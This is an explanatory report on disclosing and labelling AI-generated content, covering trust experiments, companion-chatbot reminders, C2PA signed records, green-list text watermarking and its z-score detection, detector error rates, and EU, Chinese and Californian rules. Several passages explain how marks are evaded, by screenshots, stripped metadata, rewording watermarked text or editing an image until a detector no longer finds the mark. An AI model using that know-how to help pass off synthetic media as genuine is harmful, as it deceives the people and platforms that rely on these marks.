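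Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user admitted it, so their results do not show that hiding it is safe. But a clerk who cares only about being trusted might still hide it. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as an admission does, keeping quiet loses less trust on average whenever the chance of being caught is below one in two. A purely voluntary rule would therefore penalise clerks who are honest about using AI.

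Labels can also lower trust in accurate content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people rate a headline as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. It did not make them better at telling true headlines from false ones. They assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely, which is a reason for labels to describe how much a person contributed.

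That may not be enough. In the first experiment in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 participants rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought it came from an AI, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. They rated advice attributed to a human working with an AI no higher. The German savings bank's customers, by contrast, followed their bankers' investment advice about as closely when they knew an AI had helped. Perhaps a banker in the branch is more reassuring than the word "human" on a screen, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

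### Sympathy from software

A kind message seems to lose some of its value when people learn that AI wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people who had described an emotional situation. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers attributed some to humans. People found the replies attributed to humans more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. This benefit came mainly from replies that claimed to share a feeling or to care, claims that would be false coming from a machine. The benefit shrank if people suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

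An AI's replies can be good enough to offset the effect of labelling them as AI. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but less so when people knew the messages came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that when the researchers labelled both kinds of message accurately, people felt equally heard.

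Disclosure can deprive people of comfort, but it can also let them choose a human reply. In the four studies reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), with 691 participants in all, people knew which replies came from an AI. They chose the human replies 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated the AI's replies higher. The gap in ratings was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale in the first two studies, but only about 0.2 when the researchers used human replies selected for their quality. The pattern was the same in the fourth study, where people described events from their own lives.

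Wenger and colleagues call this a paradox, but preferring a human reply need not be a mistake. Someone whose father has died may want another person to be sorry about it, which an AI's reply cannot provide, however well phrased. If a message comforts readers only because they believe a person wrote it, they might also refuse that comfort if asked beforehand. The preference was modest, though, and in two of the studies about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time. The human replies also all came from strangers, so the results are weak evidence about sympathy from a friend.

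### Reminders on companion apps

Some American states require companion chatbots to remind users repeatedly that they are not talking to a human. The evidence both for and against this requirement is thin.

Most users of these apps don't need to be told that they are talking to AI. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a "dual consciousness", in which people know that the chatbot cannot care for them but feel attached to it anyway. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argue that reminders could strengthen the attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and confiding brings them closer to it. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the two researchers warn that telling isolated people that their only source of support is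 not a person could deepen their distress and, in the worst case, contribute to suicidal thoughts. They based their opinion paper on related research and did not test reminders.

The case for reminders rests largely on individual tragedies. Tech Policy Press' *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design* mentions a Florida teenager whose suicide people blamed on his relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, and argues that chatbots should imitate humans less. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which sets out principles for testing chatbots, cites cases in which people who saw a chatbot as human-like were harmed by following its advice or putting it before other people. It concedes that the cases are too few to establish the risk statistically, but notes that firms often recall other products after only a few deaths.

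*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also summarises a trial of companion chatbots, which found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. However, users who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. This gives some reason to make chatbots seem less human, but no reason to think that reminding users they are talking to an AI would achieve this.

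The individual cases support the same conclusion, because the banner appears only every three hours and the companion sounds human the rest of the time. Most ordinary sessions also end before the first three-hour reminder. Someone who chats for forty minutes every night would see the notice at the start of each session but never a reminder.

A trial could randomly assign users to receive a notice only at the start, reminders at fixed times, or reminders that pause during a distressing conversation, then track their loneliness and contact with other people for several months. It would need clinical supervision because of the risk that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe.

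### When to tell people, and in what words

Telling customers later in the process softened the fall in sales that Luo and colleagues found. An advantage of waiting is that customers can judge the chatbot by how well it answers instead of by what they expect of machines. But by then they have given it their time, and perhaps their bank statements, on the false assumption that it was a person. European firms do not have this option, because they must tell customers by the first interaction.

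A firm can also comply with a disclosure rule while undermining its purpose. When Xu and colleagues gave the freight chatbot interjections and filler words, like those that made Google's Duplex notorious, drivers became more likely to respond and to show interest in an order, even when the chatbot had identified itself. The drivers may have just found it more pleasant to talk to. But a regulator who wants disclosure to keep people alert would have to consider how the chatbot speaks as well as whether it identifies itself at the start.

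"You are chatting with an AI" may change little for the plumber, who probably assumes that a chat window is software. A more useful notice might read: "This AI can take your application, but a loan officer decides. It will also offer you payment insurance, which is optional." The plumber would learn who makes the decision and what the bank is trying to sell. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a statement of purpose is only as honest as the firm that writes it, and they want such statements to be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the notice with the instructions the bank gave its chatbot.

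### Separating informed choice from aversion

An experiment can show whether a notice helps people choose or just puts them off only if it includes offers they ought to refuse. Suppose one chatbot makes 1,000 offers that would save the customer €300 and 1,000 that would cost them €300. Any customer who asks can check the terms. The researchers would put up the money, as they did at the German savings bank. Half the customers, chosen at random, learn that the caller is an AI. The figures below are invented and show results for 2,000 offers in each case.

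| Result | Accept a good offer | Accept a bad offer | Customers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 20% | 20% | €0 |
| Notice, and customers avoid the chatbot | 4% | 4% | €0 |
| Notice, and customers check the terms | 18% | 5% | €39,000 |

In the second row, sales fall by 80% and customers choose no better. They break even only because half the offers are bad. If nine in ten were good, customers would gain €96,000 without the notice and €19,200 with it, so their aversion would cost them €76,800. In the third row, the notice makes people careful, so a fall in sales is a sign that it works.

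A customer may reasonably prefer a person even if it costs more, so money is an incomplete measure. The researchers could therefore let everyone try both the chatbot and a human clerk, then choose between using the chatbot now and waiting ten minutes for the clerk. Customers who still wait have made an informed choice, even if the clerk's terms are no better. If a customer who first refused the chatbot happily uses it after the trial, the refusal was probably a reaction to the label.

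The customers who received no notice should also learn at the end that they dealt with an AI, and be able to cancel free of charge. If most of those who accepted a good offer kept it, the firm could fairly argue that hiding the AI had not deprived them of anything they cared about. If many gave up €300 because a machine had sold them the offer, it would be hard to argue that the information was irrelevant.

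## Whether AI-generated content can be marked reliably

The researchers in those experiments knew which messages came from an AI, so they could label every one correctly. A social media platform that receives a video of a flooded town usually doesn't know how it was made. To label it, the platform needs either a mark it can read, left by the tool that made the video, or software that can estimate from the video itself whether AI made it.

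### A signed record attached to the file

Many camera makers, AI companies and news organisations support a standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which oversees it. Provenance means where a file came from and what has happened to it since. If the plumber's bank used an AI tool to make a video about repayments, the standard would work roughly like this:

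1. The tool writes a record stating that it generated the video, and when.
2. It calculates a short code from the video's data and adds the code to the record. Any change to that data would almost certainly produce a different code.
3. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches it to the file.
4. A browser or platform checks the signature with a matching public key and recalculates the code. If someone has changed the record or the data that the code covers, the check fails.

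A successful check shows whose key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is true. For example, a camera that signs its photos would also sign a photo of a screen showing a fake image. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, notes that trust in the content still depends on trust in the signer.

According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the standard's only security claims are that software following it can detect tampering with the record and changes to certain parts of the file. The standard does not guarantee that the software will detect changes elsewhere in the file, or that two programs will agree on whether a record is valid.

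Most people who want to avoid the record can take a screenshot, which doesn't copy it, or delete it before posting, so they don't need to attack it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that to deter this, a platform would have to treat a missing record as suspicious. That would be fair only if genuine photos normally carried records too, which would require platforms and the makers of cameras and editing programs to cooperate.

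### A signal inside the content

A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself, so it can survive when the attached record is lost. In text, the signal is in the choice of words, because a language model gives each possible next word a probability and picks among the likely ones. In one well-known method, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, then makes the green words slightly more likely. After "the bank will", for example, "send" and "transfer" might both fit, and the model would favour whichever was green. The split changes from word to word, so readers are unlikely to notice anything.

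Someone with the key can repeat the splits and count the green words. If a person wrote the text, about half of its T words should be green, with a standard deviation of √T/2. For a text with G green words, the detector calculates

z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2),

which measures how far the count is from what chance would produce. With 130 green words out of 200, z is 4.2, and fewer than one human text in 50,000 would score that high. With 13 out of 20, the same proportion, about 13% of human texts would. The method therefore needs a fairly long text. It also needs one that nobody has rewritten much. If someone rewords half of the 200 words, the count falls to about 115, which about one human text in 50 would reach. A quoted contract clause carries almost no signal at any length, because the model has no choice of words.

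Text with a high watermark score probably came from a model that uses the detector's key. A low score does not show that a person wrote the text, since it could come from another company's model or from an open model that someone runs with the watermark switched off.

The company that holds the key also has to decide who may check for the watermark. Paul Friedl, in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (2026), describes this as a dilemma, because making a detector more widely available also makes it easier to evade. A forger with access can keep editing a picture until the detector no longer finds the watermark.

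Image watermarks rely on changes too slight for people to see. Google's SynthID now also marks content from OpenAI's tools. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and Nvidia as further partners. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) tested or reviewed several companies' detectors. Google's detector failed to recognise an AI image in a photo of a screen, and heavy compression or editing can also defeat it. Meta uses a different watermark, and Reuters found in July that Meta's detector missed some of the company's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the watermark should survive common edits but that heavy cropping may remove it.

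### Judging content that carries no mark

The remaining method needs no cooperation from whoever made the content. Developers train a detector on many examples of AI-made and human-made material, and the detector estimates the probability that a new item is AI-made. Nvidia's video detector, for instance, checks each frame for statistical traces and then scores the whole clip. The EBU had mixed results with the demonstration version.

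This kind of detector might catch a forger who uses a tool without watermarks. But its evidence is indirect, so it may miss the output of a new model if its examples included none from that model, and it may flag human work that looks unusual. AI companies could help by supplying fresh examples, and Friedl argues that large ones should share responsibility for building detectors because they know the telltale signs of their own models.

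The reliability of a flag also depends on how common AI content is. Suppose a platform runs a detector on 10,000 items, and the detector catches 95% of AI-made items and wrongly flags 1% of human-made ones.

| | 5% are AI-made | 50% are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made items | 500 | 5,000 |
| AI-made items flagged | 475 | 4,750 |
| Human items wrongly flagged | 95 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 99% |
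| Share of unflagged items that are AI-made | 0.3% | 4.8% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but in the first, where AI content is rare, one in six flagged items is a person's own work. In the second, where AI content is common, flags are more reliable and clean results are less reliable. If heavy compression raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 5%, half of the flags in the first column would be wrong, compared with one in twenty in the second.

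### What the EU requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act places duties on both the companies that build AI tools (providers) and the firms that publish with them. Besides the duty to identify chatbots, Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form and make them detectable. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as that is technically feasible. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers must also make sure that people who come across the content have a way to check it.

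The marking duty has exceptions for standard editing and for changes that do not substantially alter the original. A tool that corrects grammar, translates a text or removes red-eye from a photo does not have to mark the result, but one that summarises an article or adds a person to a photo does. The duty does not cover computer code.

Article 50(4) concerns labels that people can see or hear. A firm must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. If the plumber's bank put an AI copy of its chief executive in the repayment video, it would have to label the video. Its private letters to the plumber would need no label because the bank doesn't publish them. Someone who shares a deepfake on social media in a purely personal capacity doesn't have to label it either, but the company behind the tool must still mark it.

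Published text doesn't need the label if a person has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check or a cursory approval doesn't count, and the exception no longer applies if an AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. These conditions are sensible but as hard to verify as the loan officer's review.

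Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking duty in Article 50(2). The Slovenian regulator AKOS stresses in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this extra time did not cover the other duties. The marking duty now applies to both old and new systems, but the deadline passed too recently to tell how many comply.

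### The code of practice

The Commission published a voluntary code in June 2026 that explains how to comply. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), providers that sign it generally agree to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is good enough. The commitment to use both covers images, audio, video and text inside a file, whereas plain text pasted into an email has nowhere to carry signed metadata. Firms that publish deepfakes agree to display an EU icon or an equivalent label.

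IPTC (2026), from the news industry's standards body, explains that signatories must also preserve marks already in the content their systems process, forbid users from removing them, and offer a means of detection. A fact-checker may now have to upload a picture to one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must have a common way to send such a query to the right detector.

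According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, including 103 that signed the section for providers. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, a popular image generator, is not on the list. Firms that do not sign must still obey the law, but they have to show by other means that their methods are adequate.

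The code leaves detectors for unmarked content optional because they are not yet mature enough. Friedl accepts that they are unreliable but thinks the code dismisses them too early, since they may be the only thing that works against someone who strips the marks. An investigator can still use an unreliable detector's result as a lead, but it would be a poor basis for automatically labelling everyone's photos.

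### China and California

China's rules are broader than the EU's. Since 1 September 2025, they have required both visible and technical labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). The rules apply to platforms and users as well as AI companies.

China has also enforced its rules on a large scale. In February 2026, regulators announced that they had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items (TechNode, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content*, 2026). In April they acted against three apps, including the video editor CapCut, for labelling failures (TechNode, *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content*, 2026). These totals do not show what share of AI content carries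 a label, and they combine missing labels with other offences, such as fabricated stories. A four-month campaign that began at the end of April also targeted AI material with "harmful values" (Xinhua, *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production*, 2026), so inspections for labels can easily become part of wider censorship.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, but it does not cover text. Their providers must put hidden marks in images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and offer a free detector, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains. The state can impose penalties, but individuals cannot sue under the law.

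From 1 January 2027, large platforms in California will have to detect provenance data and show users whether content is AI-made, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for large online platforms*. In 2028, makers of cameras and phones will have to let users add provenance data to what they record. The EU's Article 50 places no such duty on platforms. The Commission only encourages them to preserve marks and help people detect AI content.

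### How often platforms show the marks

A mark does not help viewers if the platform ignores it. In 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled only 169, about a third. Pinterest did best with images but labelled only 55%.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, and published the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first test.

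Some labelling failures were due to the tools that made the content. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026). Meta's AI tool did not appear to add C2PA records, although Meta helps run the coalition behind the standard. The results also varied with the device Indicator used to upload a file.

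Moderate losses at each stage add up. Suppose AI tools mark 90% of their output, 80% of the marks survive editing and upload, and platforms display 70% of those. Viewers would then see a label on

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50%

of AI content. To reach 95%, each of the three stages would have to succeed more than 98% of the time.

Public detectors were not ready either when the new laws took effect. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 large providers in August 2026 and found that seven had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the existing detectors recognised all the images from its own company's tool. These audits all predate the EU's December deadline and California's platform duties, so they are a baseline for judging the laws rather than evidence that the laws have failed.

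Even when a label appears, it may have little effect. The Dais' *Human or AI*, a Canadian study, found that small labels made no meaningful difference to whether people trusted or shared content. A full-screen label that hid the content until the user dismissed it did reduce exposure, but no platform uses one. As in the persuasion experiments, telling people that something is AI-made does not necessarily make them wary of it.

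### Trusted fakes and doubted recordings

If platforms label some fakes, people may start to assume that anything without a label is real. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect with fact-check warnings in 2020. Participants were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines when none carried a warning, and 36.2% of unmarked false headlines when other false headlines carried one. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked true headlines as true.

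AI labels could have a smaller effect than those warnings, which were about whether a story was false, because an AI label describes only how the content was made. But in Indicator's March test, two thirds of TikTok's AI content carried no label, so viewers who treated a missing label as reassurance would often be wrong.

People can also dismiss real recordings as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the advantage this gives to dishonest people the "liar's dividend". In 2023 it emerged that Tesla's lawyers, defending a lawsuit over a fatal crash, had argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the company's driver-assistance system might be deepfakes, an argument the judge did not accept.

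Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic on more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but generally not when it was a video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so the video result is only partly reassuring. Unreliable detectors could make the tactic more effective. In the first column of the table above, the detector wrongly flags 95 genuine items, and anyone embarrassed by one of them could cite the flag as proof of forgery.

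### Labelling fakes or signing originals

Camera makers and publishers could use the same signed records to authenticate genuine content, instead of marking what AI makes. The two approaches fail in different ways when few people take part. The table gives the chance that an unmarked item is AI-made, assuming every mark is correct.

| Share of all items that are AI-made | Share of the relevant items that carry a mark | If only AI items carry marks | If only genuine items carry marks |
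|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 3.6% | 7% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.3% | 51% |
| 50% | 30% | 41% | 59% |
| 50% | 95% | 4.8% | 95% |

When AI content is rare and few genuine photos carry a signature, a missing signature is almost no evidence that an item is AI-made. In the first row, 93% of unsigned items are genuine, and a platform that hid them would mostly penalize people with older phones. Even with 95% adoption, about half of unsigned items would be genuine if 5% of content were AI-made. A missing signature becomes strong evidence only when adoption is almost universal and AI content is common.

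A missing AI label is most reassuring when nearly all AI items carry one. But the table makes this approach look better than it is, because the unlabelled items would not be a random sample. Forgers have good reason to remove a label or choose a tool that does not add one, so the most harmful fakes would be heavily over-represented among the unlabelled items. People with genuine recordings often want to prove that they are genuine. This is a strong reason to prefer signatures where people are likely to lie and a mistake would do serious harm, such as in news photos, court evidence and messages from a bank.

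Digital signatures can be useful against impersonation long before most people adopt them. If a bank signed all its videos and its app checked the signatures, a fake video in the bank's name would fail the check even if no other company signed its videos. But photographers who would be in danger if identified need to be able to leave their names out of the record. A signed photo or video of a staged scene will also still pass the check.

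AI labels are better suited to the large volume of ordinary content from people who are not trying to deceive. They could work well there if a few companies make most of the tools, those companies mark nearly everything, and platforms lose few of the marks. Three platforms' perfect record with OpenAI's content suggests that this is technically achievable, but YouTube's overall rate of about 50% suggests that it needs much wider cooperation.

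Detectors are needed for content that neither method covers, but how a firm can use them depends on their false alarm rate. Suppose the bank uses the detector from the earlier example to check 10,000 identity photos, 50 of which are AI forgeries. It would catch about 48 forgeries and wrongly flag about 100 genuine customers, so only about a third of its flags would be correct. The bank should ask the people it flags for another form of identification instead of refusing them automatically. If the detector wrongly flagged only one in a thousand genuine photos, more than four in five flags would be correct, and the bank could reasonably hold those applications until the customer replied.
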